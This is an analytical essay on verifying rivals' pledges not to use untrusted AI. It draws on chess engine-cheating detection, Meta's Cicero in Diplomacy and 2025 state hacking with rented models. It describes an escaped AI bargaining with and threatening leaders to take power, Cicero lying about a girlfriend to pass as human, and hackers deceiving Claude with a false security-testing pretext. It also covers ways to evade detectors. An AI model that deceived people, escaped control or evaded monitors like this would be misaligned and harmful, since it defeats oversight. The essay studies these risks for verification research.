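# Verifying that a rival is not secretly using untrusted AI

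## What a pledge against untrusted AI forbids, and what checking it involves

A pledge against untrusted AI is a promise between rivals that neither will use an AI system whose aims it cannot vouch for. The rivals may be states, armies, political movements or companies, and the promise may be a signed text or a tacit understanding. Like other forms of arms control, it depends on verification, the means by which one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping its word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, gives the usual reason: states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them weaker.

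In a hypothetical civil war, a government and a rebel movement both already use commercial AI models to translate intercepted radio traffic, sort drone footage and draft orders. Then a much more capable system appears. It may have escaped from the company that built it, or a foreign sponsor may be passing it around. Neither side knows what it would do if it gained power. It offers both sides help with targeting, hacking and planning offensives. Through a mediator, the two commands promise each other to refuse.

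Accepting such help against a human rival counts as enlisting the AI. An AI is untrusted if, as far as anyone can tell, it may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. The system in the example could turn out to be harmless, but the pledge still forbids enlisting it, because a faction might not discover that it is harmful until it is too late to get rid of it.

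### Why a faction would accept the help, and what it risks

An AI with its own goals could offer a lot to the weaker side in a conflict. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, imagines an AI that has escaped human control approaching the leaders of countries that trail in AI or stand outside the international order. It offers them technology to catch up, and in return asks for workers and for server farms that it would control. Shulman concedes that trust would be a problem, but a government could start dealing without much trust because it would see the value of some of the goods at once. A government that refuses also risks another government or organisation taking the deal.

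Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman replied that the AI could combine offers with threats, including threats to the lives of individual leaders, and could argue its case better than any human negotiator. Patel also suggested that the AI might pose as a human group, such as a criminal syndicate that no cloud company will rent servers to. This possibility is harder to address in a pledge, because a faction could enlist an untrusted AI without knowing it, and even a sincere denial would not prove that it had kept the pledge.

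The military gain could come quickly because much of it would come from software. Shulman says American forces in the initial invasions of the two Iraq wars inflicted about 100 casualties for each one they suffered, and he attributes much of that to accurate weapons. Better use of sensor data could similarly improve equipment that a faction already owns.

The faction risks winning the war for the AI instead of for itself. Shulman compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. The Spaniards were too few to win a direct fight, and most of the force that overthrew the empire came from local groups with grievances against it. In time the Spaniards subjugated those allies as well. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how small groups might seize power, describes a similar case, in which plotters who do not realise that their AI is misaligned might succeed for a while,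 until the AI takes power itself. The human enemy is at risk too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a state with a decisive lead in AI might rule over the others, but an AI that escaped control might rule over all of them.

These are scenarios, and the conquest of Mexico is one case picked from many. Other factions have taken help from stronger allies and kept their independence, as the American colonists did when they accepted French money, ships and troops against Britain. One could judge an AI with its own goals like any other foreign ally, but it may differ in what it still controls when the war ends. The French army went home, whereas an AI that ran a faction's targeting, wrote its software and controlled its server farms would remain inside the equipment the faction might use to resist it. The main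 question is whether people could remove such an AI, and nobody knows the answer for one that nobody can vouch for. Forethought adds that plotters are less likely to use an AI that is obviously misaligned. They are more likely to be tempted by a system about which the evidence is mixed, so a pledge has to cover systems of that kind.

### Why "no untrusted AI" is harder to check than "no AI"

Even a ban on all AI would be hard to check. Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists the obstacles: AI software runs without leaving visible marks, even engineers often cannot understand how it works, and states guard it closely. Under a total ban, solid proof that software had picked a target would be enough to establish a violation. It would not be enough in the civil war above, because both commands use permitted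 AI every day. The government would have to show that the rebels' strikes came from the forbidden system and not from a commercial model of the kind its own analysts use.

Arms control has faced a similar problem. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the two looked identical from the outside but carried different arrangements of warheads. Verification could rely on physical measurements that trained experts on both sides could check against objective standards. But two AI systems with very different aims may have no physical difference that an inspector could measure. No measurement reveals in advance that an AI system will do harm, and the methods for reading a neural network's inner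 workings are too immature for experts to accept their results as conclusive. Rendall and colleagues similarly write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

A treaty can avoid part of the difficulty by regulating how states make AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a detailed plan under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used to train a model, track the chips, and leave today's safe applications alone. A pledge against untrusted AI restricts use instead. Copies of the forbidden model may already exist, so each party has to monitor which models the others run.

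Baker and colleagues consider rules on use, and they find that whatever the rule, much of the work is identifying which models, data and code a party used. But their methods, which rest largely on accounting for AI chips, address activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. Most of these methods would miss a frontier model run on a small scale, which Baker and colleagues concede might also be dangerous. For example, a general could probably get one good plan of attack with far fewer chips.

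The wording of the pledge also determines what an accuser has to prove. If the pledge names a forbidden model, the accuser must show that this exact model was used, and a cheat can modify it slightly and dispute that it is the same model. If the pledge lists the permitted models instead, the accuser need only show that a model not on the list was used. But each party then has to account for everything it runs, which means revealing more of its secrets to a rival during inspection. A pledge that forbade only running an untrusted AI would not stop a faction from using software or a battle plan that the AI had written on a sponsor's servers abroad.

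### Which AI, for whom, and how soon

Checking a suspected breach has four parts. Detection means establishing that an AI took part in an operation. Model identification means establishing which model it was, and so whether the pledge forbade it. Attribution means establishing which person, organisation or state the AI was acting for. Timely detection means getting these answers early enough to deny the violator its advantage.

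*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article, describes a fictional case in which an AI is clearly responsible, but it is unclear which AI or for whom it acted. In 2030 a householder lets an AI agent (a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it plans and acts over many steps) speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies and a crowd-sourced mapping service. Three months later two FBI agents visit because the home network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's. The AI agent that approved the routing gave a name and build number that nobody will claim, and others shut down months ago. The only person known to be involved had simply tapped "Yes" on a phone.

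Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which ties an AI's every action to some human principal, from "thick" identification, which tells AI agents apart as actors with their own goals. Thin identification is the same as attribution. Thick identification requires knowing more than which model is acting, since copies of one model can work for different people and towards different goals, and a single agent may combine several models. One copy of the untrusted system in the civil war could be helping the rebels while another robs them.

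To show that the rebels broke the pledge, the government has to establish that an AI was used, that the pledge forbids that model, and that it was acting for the rebels. Suppose the government finds that the forbidden system broke into its command network. The rebels may still have kept their word, because the system could have been acting for a foreign sponsor or for no one. Or suppose the government learns from a rebel officer's captured laptop that an AI planned last month's offensive. That AI was working for the rebels, but the pledge may permit the model. Either discovery would look like proof in the news, but neither establishes all three facts.

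### What an accusation is worth

Any test for forbidden AI will sometimes flag a party that kept its pledge. The rate of these false alarms can matter more than the share of cheats the test catches.

Suppose 1,000 rivals have made pledges and 100 of them are cheating. A test catches 80% of the cheats and wrongly accuses 10% of the honest parties. It accuses 80 of the 100 cheats and 90 of the 900 honest parties, so 47% of its accusations are right. A clean result is much more reliable. The test clears 830 parties, of whom 20 are cheats, so a cleared rival has a 2.4% chance of being a cheat.

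If half the rivals cheat, the same test produces 400 correct accusations and 50 false ones, so 89% of its accusations are right. Its clean results become less reliable, because 100 of the 550 parties it clears, or 18%, are cheating. In general, if *p* is the share of rivals who cheat, *d* the chance of catching a cheat and *f* the chance of accusing an honest party, an accusation is right with probability *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

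| Rivals who cheat | Cheats caught | Honest parties accused | Accusations that are right | Cleared parties who cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 53% | 0% |
| 10% | 80% | 1% | 90% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% | none cleared |

Catching every cheat would raise the chance that an accusation is correct only from 47% to 53%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 90%. The last row describes a detector that recognises AI perfectly but cannot tell one model from another, in a war where everyone uses AI. It flags every rival, so the chance that an accusation is correct is just the share of rivals who cheat, and the accuser learns nothing.

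Nobody knows beforehand how many rivals cheat, and the probability that an alarm is right depends on that rate. A mediator who thinks 10% of rivals cheat would put that probability at 47%, while a commander who thinks half of them cheat would put it at 89%, and both would be reasoning correctly. Better evidence would bring their estimates closer together, but repeating the test can also harm honest parties. If an honest party is tested every month, and each month's errors are independent, it has a 72% chance of being falsely accused at least once within a year. Accusations from two independent methods are stronger evidence. If 10% of rivals cheat, two such accusations against the same party raise the probability of guilt to 88%, provided the methods do not share a flaw. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent methods of verification and include false alarms among the criteria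 for judging each one. They also warn that methods which rely on sampling and approximation may struggle to tell a small violation from statistical noise.

### Detection in time to respond

Arms control has never required perfect verification. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gave the best-known definition of effective verification, which Mittelsteadt quotes from a 1996 Senate report on the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the other side exceeds the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the verifier should be able to detect this "in time to respond effectively" and so deny it the benefit. In *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the CIA's deputy director applied nearly the same test to the INF Treaty and said the treaty passed it. He added that the ability to detect and respond also helps to deter violations. This deterrent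 effect depends on how the chance of being caught changes the value of cheating.

Nitze's wording tolerates small breaches. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but it arguably did little to help shoot down American missiles, so a verifier who found it late would have lost little. The seriousness of enlisting an untrusted AI is harder to judge. A rebel command might get only a modest battlefield advantage from the system in the example and still give the system the server farm it was trying to get. That breach would be minor in purely military terms, but it could be the most important one for both factions.

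Inspectors may also have little time to catch the use of untrusted AI. A state needs years to build a missile force, which gives inspectors many chances to notice, but an AI could produce a plan of attack in an afternoon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more ambitious aim of making cheating many times harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. That delay could mean years of warning for training, but an hour's planning session slowed by the same factor would give only about four days.

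To respond usefully, a faction that catches its rival using untrusted AI must also know which system it is and where it runs. A state that caught its rival with forbidden missiles could restore the balance by building its own. If a faction responds the same way here, the untrusted AI ends up working for both armies. Useful responses instead take away the AI's help, by changing codes it has broken, cutting power to its servers, or persuading its sponsor to withdraw it.

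## Chess and Diplomacy: finding hidden machine help from play alone

Tournament chess forbids outside help, and since the 2000s organisers have most feared help from engines, programs that choose better moves than any human can. A grandmaster who reads a single engine move off a hidden phone is like a commander who secretly uses an AI. In both cases a human makes every visible move, and the opponent has to judge from those moves whether a machine chose them.

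Chess organisers search players and ban phones, but their main statistical defence does not require watching the player. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master, wrote in *Littlewood's Law* (2013) that this defence aims to test whether a player's moves correlate "too closely" with those of strong programs.

### Regan's test, step by step

An engine first analyses the positions that the player faced after the opening and scores the available moves. Regan then has to estimate how often an honest player of the same strength would have picked the engine's top-scoring move. *Arbiters Corner April 2025* (Regan, 2025), an explanation written for tournament officials, reports that players with an Elo rating (a measure of strength based on results) near 2100 match the engine Stockfish on about 50% of moves on average. The average rises only from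 39% at a rating of 1400, a modest club player's level, to 61% at 2800, a world champion's level.

Averages are too crude to support an accusation, because about one position in five has a forced or obvious move that anybody would find. The full test therefore makes a separate prediction for every position. Regan's slides *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* give a simple version of the model. If the engine scores a move δ below the best one, the chance that the player chooses it is *p*₁ · exp(−(δ/*s*)ᶜ), where *p*₁ is the chance of choosing the best move. A player with a low *s*, or sensitivity, notices small differences between moves, and a player with a high *c*, or consistency, avoids large mistakes. Regan fits *s* and *c* to the games of many players at each rating.

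The last step compares the number of moves that matched the engine's first choice, *M*, with the number expected, *E*. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, use the z-score *z* = (*M* − *E*) / √*V*. *E* is the sum of the predicted chances of a match, *r*, over all positions, and the variance *V* is the sum of *r*(1 − *r*). The z-score is how far *M* is above *E*, in standard deviations. A forced move has *r* close to 1, so it adds almost equally to *M* and *E* and hardly changes the score.

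Suppose for simplicity that a 2100 player has a 50% chance of matching the engine's move in every position. Over 100 moves the player should make about 50 matches, with a standard deviation of 5, so 60 matches give a z-score of 2 and 75 give a z-score of 5. If the same player matched at the world champion's rate of 61%, the z-score would reach 5 after about 500 moves, or 17 games with 30 analysed moves each.

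Forced moves explain some suspiciously high rates of agreement with an engine. Accusers of the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik pointed out that more than 80% of his moves in one disputed game matched the best engine of the time. Regan confirmed the figure but found that the rate was normal once he removed the forced moves, according to ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating*. He also warns officials that amateur analysis can be biased, because an engine's preferred move changes as it searches and an accuser may count a match if the player's move ranked first at any point.

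Officials can get a screening result within an hour of the games finishing. The screening compares players with broad averages, and Regan does not allow judgments based on it. The full test takes hours of computation per game, and it often gives a normal score to a player the screening flagged.

Moves alone give only a rough estimate of a player's strength. From an 18-game tournament in Montreal in 1979, Regan estimated Anatoly Karpov's level of play at 2625, give or take 155 points, and Mikhail Tal's at 2730, give or take 185. Their official ratings were 2705 and 2615, respectively. They shared first place, and the estimates are too imprecise to tell with any confidence who played better.

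### What FIDE accepts as proof

FIDE, the international chess federation, has approved only Regan's method. It combines three measures into one z-score: matches with the engine's first choice, moves equal in value to that choice, and how far the player's moves fell short on average. Under FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), which took effect that November, a score above 5.00 in an in-person game creates a presumption of cheating without any other evidence, and the player then has to prove innocence. The online threshold is 4.25. A score of 2.50 or more can support other evidence, such as video or the opinion of grandmasters.

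The bell curve gives the false alarm rate at each level. Regan counts nearly 100,000 results by individual players each year in FIDE events with prizes, so the last column below shows roughly how many honest players a year would pass each level by luck.

| z-score | Honest results that reach it | Expected among 100,000 honest results |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 621 |
| 4.00 | 1 in 31,574 | 3 |
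| 4.25 | 1 in about 93,500 | 1 |
| 5.00 | 1 in almost 3.5 million | 0.03 |

At 2.50 the test would flag hundreds of honest players a year, so FIDE uses that level only to support other evidence. The two higher thresholds differ because cheating is much rarer in person. Regan puts the rate at about one player in 10,000 over the board, perhaps one in 5,000, and between 1% and 2% online. Among 10,000 players in person, a threshold of 4 would catch at most one cheat and flag about 0.3 honest players on average, so the odds that a flagged player cheated would be only about 3 to 1. A threshold of 5 raises them to about 350 to 1. The same base-rate effect weakened accusations between factions. The 350 to 1 figure also assumes that every cheat scores above 5, and if only a tenth of them do, the odds fall to 35 to 1.

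These rates also depend on scores following the bell curve far out in its tail. Regan's slides, *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, describe validating the model on millions of randomised trials. That is a serious check, but a few million honest trials should produce only about one score above 5, so the rates for the rarest false alarms are partly extrapolated.

### Carlsen against Niemann

On 4 September 2022 Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat the world champion Magnus Carlsen in person at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day, and Chess.com, the largest online chess platform, closed Niemann's account. Niemann admitted cheating online at the ages of 12 and 16, but denied doing so in other prize events or while streaming his games. Carlsen then said publicly that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently,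 than he had admitted.

Chess.com answered with its *Hans Niemann Report* (2022), which alleged that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. It listed 11 events and matches between July 2015 and August 2020, some with prize money, totaling 112 games. He was streaming during 25 of those games. Chess.com also said he had confessed in a private call in 2020. Regan told the company he believed Niemann had cheated in two prize events in 2015 and 2017 and in numerous matches in 2020.

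For the over-the-board games, by contrast, Chess.com concluded that nothing in its statistics raised "any red flags". It called Niemann the fastest-rising top player in modern classical chess and said several of his best events might deserve further investigation. But he ranked sixth among 13 comparable players on its measure of how closely a player's moves resembled an engine's, and he had one of the lower shares of near-perfect games. The student newspaper The Spectrum reported that Regan had analysed more than 200 of Niemann's games since 2020 and also found no evidence of cheating.

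For a while both sides claimed Regan's support. In September 2022 ChessBase reported that he saw no reason to suspect Niemann in two years of games, including online ones. He also largely endorsed Chess.com's findings, which is consistent because the last suspect match on its list took place in August 2020, just over two years earlier. Time magazine reported that Regan was dismayed by Carlsen's accusation and frustrated that Niemann's lawyers had stretched his remarks into a rejection of Chess.com's findings.

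Chess.com had banned Niemann before it wrote the report and was defending that decision, so it was hardly a neutral judge. Regan's agreement makes the online findings more credible. Chess.com also had much better evidence about the online games than about the in-person ones. Online, it recorded how long Niemann took over every move, could look for suspicious browser behaviour, and could confront him with its suspicions. It had no timing data for the in-person games, and it had built its tools for faster games.

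A list of 24 other grandmasters who confessed to cheating on the platform shows how much the extra evidence mattered. Their scores for resemblance to an engine ranged from 70 to 103, and Chess.com estimates that top players can sustain about 90 in slow games without cheating. One player from the world's top 100 had a score that did not justify action on its own. Chess.com's grandmaster analysts studied the ten games, concluded that the player had consulted an engine selectively, and obtained a confession. The list doesn't show how often the analysts suspect honest players, because it contains only people who confessed.

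*Niemann Has Likely Cheated In More Than 100 Online Chess Games* (Doggers, 2022) quotes the economist and grandmaster David Smerdon, who thought the findings would move everyone's estimate of the probability that Niemann had cheated in person towards 50%, whether they started above or below that. Smerdon saw two ways to settle the matter, either through a confession or physical evidence or through years of strong results under very strict security, and considered both unlikely.

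The courts did not decide whether Niemann had cheated, either. In October 2022 he sued Chess.com, Carlsen and others in a federal court in Missouri. Latham & Watkins, a law firm that acted in the case, describes the claims in *Cross-Discipline Latham Team Calls Checkmate on High-Profile Chess Cheating Dispute* (2023) as antitrust violations and state-law wrongs including defamation. Kotaku (2023) reported that he sought $100 million. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2023. Niemann appealed, then dropped the appeal in a settlement that August. In *Chess.com Concludes Legal Dispute With Hans Niemann, Niemann To Return To Chess.com*, the company reinstated him and stood by its findings, including that it had "no determinative evidence" of cheating in person. Carlsen acknowledged that statement and agreed to play him again.

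### A few hints leave almost no trace

Carlsen has said that one or two hints in a match would make him almost invincible, and that he would not need to be told the move, only that a winning chance existed. Another former champion, Viswanathan Anand, estimated that a single yes-or-no answer per game could be worth 150 rating points.

In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help*, Keren (2026) played two copies of Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of 1500, against each other and let a full-strength copy choose a limited number of White's moves. A win counted as 1 and a draw as half. White averaged 0.515 without help. One engine move at a random moment made no difference (0.512), but one at a well-chosen moment raised the average to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. The best rule for choosing the moment compared the gain from helping immediately with the expected gain from waiting. Human players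 rated 1500 are worse than the weakened engine at turning an advantage into a win, so Keren estimates that one well-timed engine move would raise their average to about 0.63, a gain of about 80 Elo points.

The table below sets Keren's results next to a rough calculation with Regan's formula. Keren's scores come from a simpler rule that he tested with up to four hints, and are slightly lower than his best. The z-scores are for a player who makes 30 analysed moves a game and would match the engine on 40% of them without help, which is about right for a rating of 1500. Each hint is assumed to come in a hard position where the player would have found the engine's move one time in five, so it adds 0.8 of a match on average.

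| Hints per game | White's average score | Expected z-score after 9 games | Games until it reaches 2.5 | Games until it reaches 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.9 | 71 | 282 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.8 | 18 | 71 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 2.7 | 8 | 32 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 3.6 | 5 | 18 |

A player who copied every move would reach a z-score of 5 in a single game. With one hint a game, the expected score after a nine-round tournament is 0.9, which about one honest player in five would exceed by luck. The score rises in proportion to the number of hints per game but only with the square root of the number of games, so a cheat who halves the hints can play four times as long before reaching the same score. This calculation counts only how often the player's moves match the engine's. FIDE's combined score also counts how much value the moves lose, and a hint that prevents a blunder should show up more strongly there.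 But Carlsen's kind of hint would be even harder to find, because the player would still choose the move.

Turk and Polson identify a further weakness in Regan's formula. Because it adds up matches across all positions, a cheat can take help in the hardest positions, play a little worse in the easy ones, and finish with the same total as an honest player. They propose measuring whether good moves tend to come just after the position becomes difficult, when unaided players usually do worse. Their test starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each game by a factor that is above 1 if the game was surprising and below 1 if it was ordinary. The test flags a player whose score reaches 100. An honest player has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however many games the officials check, whereas the risk of a false accusation grows with ordinary repeated testing.

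Turk and Polson tried their test on simulated players, with help set on a scale from 0 for honest play to 1 for full assistance. At 0.3 and below, the help was essentially undetectable over 60 games. The test caught 46% of cheaters at 0.5 and 98% at 0.7, where detection typically took 14 games. It flagged none of 400 honest players. But the test allows a 1% false alarm rate, far looser than FIDE's one in 3.5 million. By Turk and Polson's formula for detection time, meeting FIDE's standard would take about 48 games at 0.7 and more than 500 at 0.5. They also built the simulated cheaters to show the pattern the test looks for, and real cheaters could learn to avoid it.

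Less restrained cheating is still common online. Keren reports that Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair play rules, out of some 200 million members. A year of closures at that rate would equal 0.6% of the membership, whereas the company estimated in 2022 that fewer than 0.14% of players ever cheat. Cheating may have grown, the same people may be opening new accounts, or the earlier estimate may have been too low. The number of closures does not measure how many careful cheats remain, or how many of the closed accounts belonged to honest players.

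### Cicero and its human opponents

A rival may also notice hidden AI help in how the other side talks. The board game Diplomacy tests this better than chess. Its seven players negotiate in private, promise each other support, and then all move at once, so alliances and betrayals decide most games.

In 2022 Meta built Cicero, an AI that plays the full game of Diplomacy in English. One part predicts what the other players will do and plans Cicero's moves. A language model then writes messages to fit the plan, and filters remove messages that make no sense or would give away too much. An earlier program that learned only by playing against itself had done badly in games with several humans, because it did not follow their customs. The designers therefore penalised Cicero's planner for straying too far from human behaviour, which also made Cicero harder to recognise as a machine.

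*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, scored more than twice the human average, and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The website told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but the researchers did not tell opponents that Cicero was an AI, partly to see whether it could pass as human. They found no in-game message in which an opponent took it for a machine. One player voiced a suspicion in the chat after a game, but the league did not discover that Cicero was an AI.

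The players' silence is weak evidence that nobody suspected a machine, since a player who did might have said nothing. Cicero also gave cover stories. When another player asked where it had been after an absence from one game, it lied about a girlfriend. *AI Deception* (2023) suggests that this lie may have helped Cicero by making the player trust it as a human.

People did much better when they knew to look for a machine. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 games in which players knew a computer was taking part and marked which opponents they thought were machines. They identified Cicero reliably, though not every time. Cicero won 20 of the games, but its messages were more transactional than a good human player's, and it was less persuasive and less inclined to deceive.

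Cicero's strength came mainly from its moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, some of which could not send messages. The most useful form of communication gained a player only 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), which was within the margin of error, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. So a human who played Cicero's moves but wrote their own messages would probably have kept most of its strength without the writing that gave it away. A commander could likewise let an AI plan and continue to speak for the army. An AI that negotiated for a faction would be easier to detect, but the evidence from Cicero is dated. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), which is tiny by 2026 standards, and newer models write far more naturally.

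An expert can also recognize a machine by its unusual moves. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, a strong Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero, recalls a sister program called Diplodocus, which played a version of the game without talking. It repeatedly chose strategies that experienced humans avoid, and got very good results. Zijlstra suspects that he and others could improve their average results by copying one of these strategies, although he hates the risk of throwing away a good game. If humans copy it, the strategy will no longer be evidence of a machine. Something similar has happened in Go. Keren notes that a large study of professional games found that human decisions became better and more novel after superhuman programs appeared.

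### What chess officials have that a wartime mediator would not

A chess game leaves a complete public record that anyone can replay years later. An army sees its rival's attacks but rarely the options the rival's staff rejected, and it cannot tell a brilliant plan from a lucky one without knowing what the planners knew. A battle plan may also leave no traces outside the headquarters where it was written, whereas hackers leave traces on the machines they enter.

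The comparison also requires a copy of the suspected machine. In chess, any accuser can run Stockfish, which is free, on the disputed position. The government in the civil war described earlier would need a copy of the forbidden system, and it would come close to breaking the pledge itself if it asked that system what to do in the rebels' place. Even a close match might prove little, because the rebels' permitted AI might well recommend the same attack. Chess officials avoid this problem because the rules ban every engine.

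Chess players also supply a large sample. A nine-round tournament yields about 270 analysed moves, and officials can judge what to expect from a player's rating, which is based on earlier games. Even so, a player who took one hint a game could go undetected for hundreds of games. An army, by contrast, may launch only a handful of major offensives in a war, with new commanders, weapons and enemies each time, so no one can say how well it should have done without help. A rebel command would also need the untrusted AI most at its few decisive moments, which is when Keren found help to be most useful.

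Finally, chess has an umpire, FIDE, which can search players, require them to cooperate with an investigation, and make a suspect prove innocence. It can also punish people who make baseless accusations, including complaints based only on someone playing above their rating. Even with these powers and a record of every move, FIDE could not establish whether Niemann had cheated against Carlsen. A mediator between two armies could ask for similar rules before the fighting started, but a command would then have to show its enemy how it plans its attacks to prove its innocence.

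## State hackers who used rented AI models in 2025

A hacker who rents an AI model sends every request to a vendor, a company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. The vendor can keep a record of every request and answer. In 2025, investigators found rented models in two hacking operations that they linked to states. The vendor discovered one operation in its own records, and a captured program from the other contained the model's name.

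### What Anthropic could see

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025 by the American AI company Anthropic, describes an operation the company noticed in mid-September. Anthropic spent ten days working out the operation's extent, closing accounts as it found them. A group it labelled GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, a tool that lets the company's Claude models write and run software, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The technology news site The Stack quotes the company as having "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

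A victim of such an operation sees only what reaches its own machines. GTG-1002 relied mostly on freely available security-testing tools, so its activity would have looked much like anyone else's and need not have revealed that Claude was involved. Anthropic, by contrast, could see the operators choosing targets, Claude working on several of them in parallel, and when a human approved the next step. It could also see that the operators had lied to Claude by claiming to work for security firms doing authorised tests.

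Anthropic concluded that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Its main evidence was the speed of the attack. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests at a rate of several operations per second, which no human operator could sustain. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that it was sorting stolen information and not explaining things to a person. In one example in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human spent five to twenty minutes on the review.

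This is good evidence that software was driving the operation, but Anthropic's estimate that humans contributed 10 to 20% of the "total effort" is less reliable. Anthropic does not explain how it arrived at that figure, and the human share of the time in those examples is between about 1% and 14%. The estimate also seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had to build the framework that fed tasks to Claude, and that this was the hardest part. He thought the operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it exaggerated some findings and invented others.

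Anthropic did not catch the operation at the start because the operators had split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. A commander who asked a hosted model for a single plan of attack would also leave a record, but the request would not be fast or large enough to give the vendor a reason to look at it.

### The critics and Anthropic's replies

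The report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has attacked them. Murray (2025) explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders therefore could not tell whether they were victims too. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint and added that the techniques were all standard and detectable with existing tools. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. That may have helped those organisations defend themselves, but the public still had no indicators to check.

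Critics also objected that Anthropic had not explained why it blamed China. Within a day of the report, Mike Bell, the founder of a security firm, pointed out in *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, an SC Media commentary, that no government agency had confirmed the attribution and no victim had made a statement. He did not claim that Anthropic was wrong, and noted that confirmation often takes time.

Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose. The working hours are weak evidence, since China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines, and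 anyone can keep Chinese office hours on purpose. The overlaps with earlier groups would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders could not examine them.

Even the speed of the attack was hard for outsiders to determine. Bell's commentary quotes a rate of "thousands of requests per second", whereas the full report gives several operations per second, which is hundreds of times slower. Both rates are too fast for a person, so the conclusion that software was in control holds either way. But the rate was Anthropic's main evidence, and no reader could measure it.

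Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that regulators would stamp out open-source models. Anthropic did stand to gain from the report, which also argues that Claude's abilities are crucial for cyber defence. But it also had something to lose by announcing that its own product had helped break into companies and government agencies.

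Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would rent an American model from a company likely to catch them when they could use a private one. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. One simpler explanation is that Claude was the better tool and the operators expected to get away with it. Anthropic has since reported another suspected state group that rented Claude for espionage, which makes the choice look less strange. Saade's suggestion still matters for a pledge, because a group that might want a vendor to catch it might also want the vendor to mistake it for someone else. A foreign power that hoped to wreck the pledge in the civil war could rent the forbidden model and attack the government's networks during the rebels' working hours, to make the attack look like theirs.

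Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the 2025 case as a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". This sounds more cautious than the earlier "high confidence", although the report uses similar wording for other groups. It adds that every class of attacker Anthropic had investigated now worked in the same way. That makes the 2025 account more plausible, but it is not the independent confirmation that Bell wanted, because it also comes from Anthropic.

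### LAMEHUG: a model's name in captured code

On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, learned that officials were receiving emails that appeared to come from a ministry. The attachment contained a program that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. CERT-UA reported in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025) that the program used a language model to write commands and then ran them on the victim's computer. The commands collected basic information about the machine and copied documents. The model was Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. LAMEHUG reached it through Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

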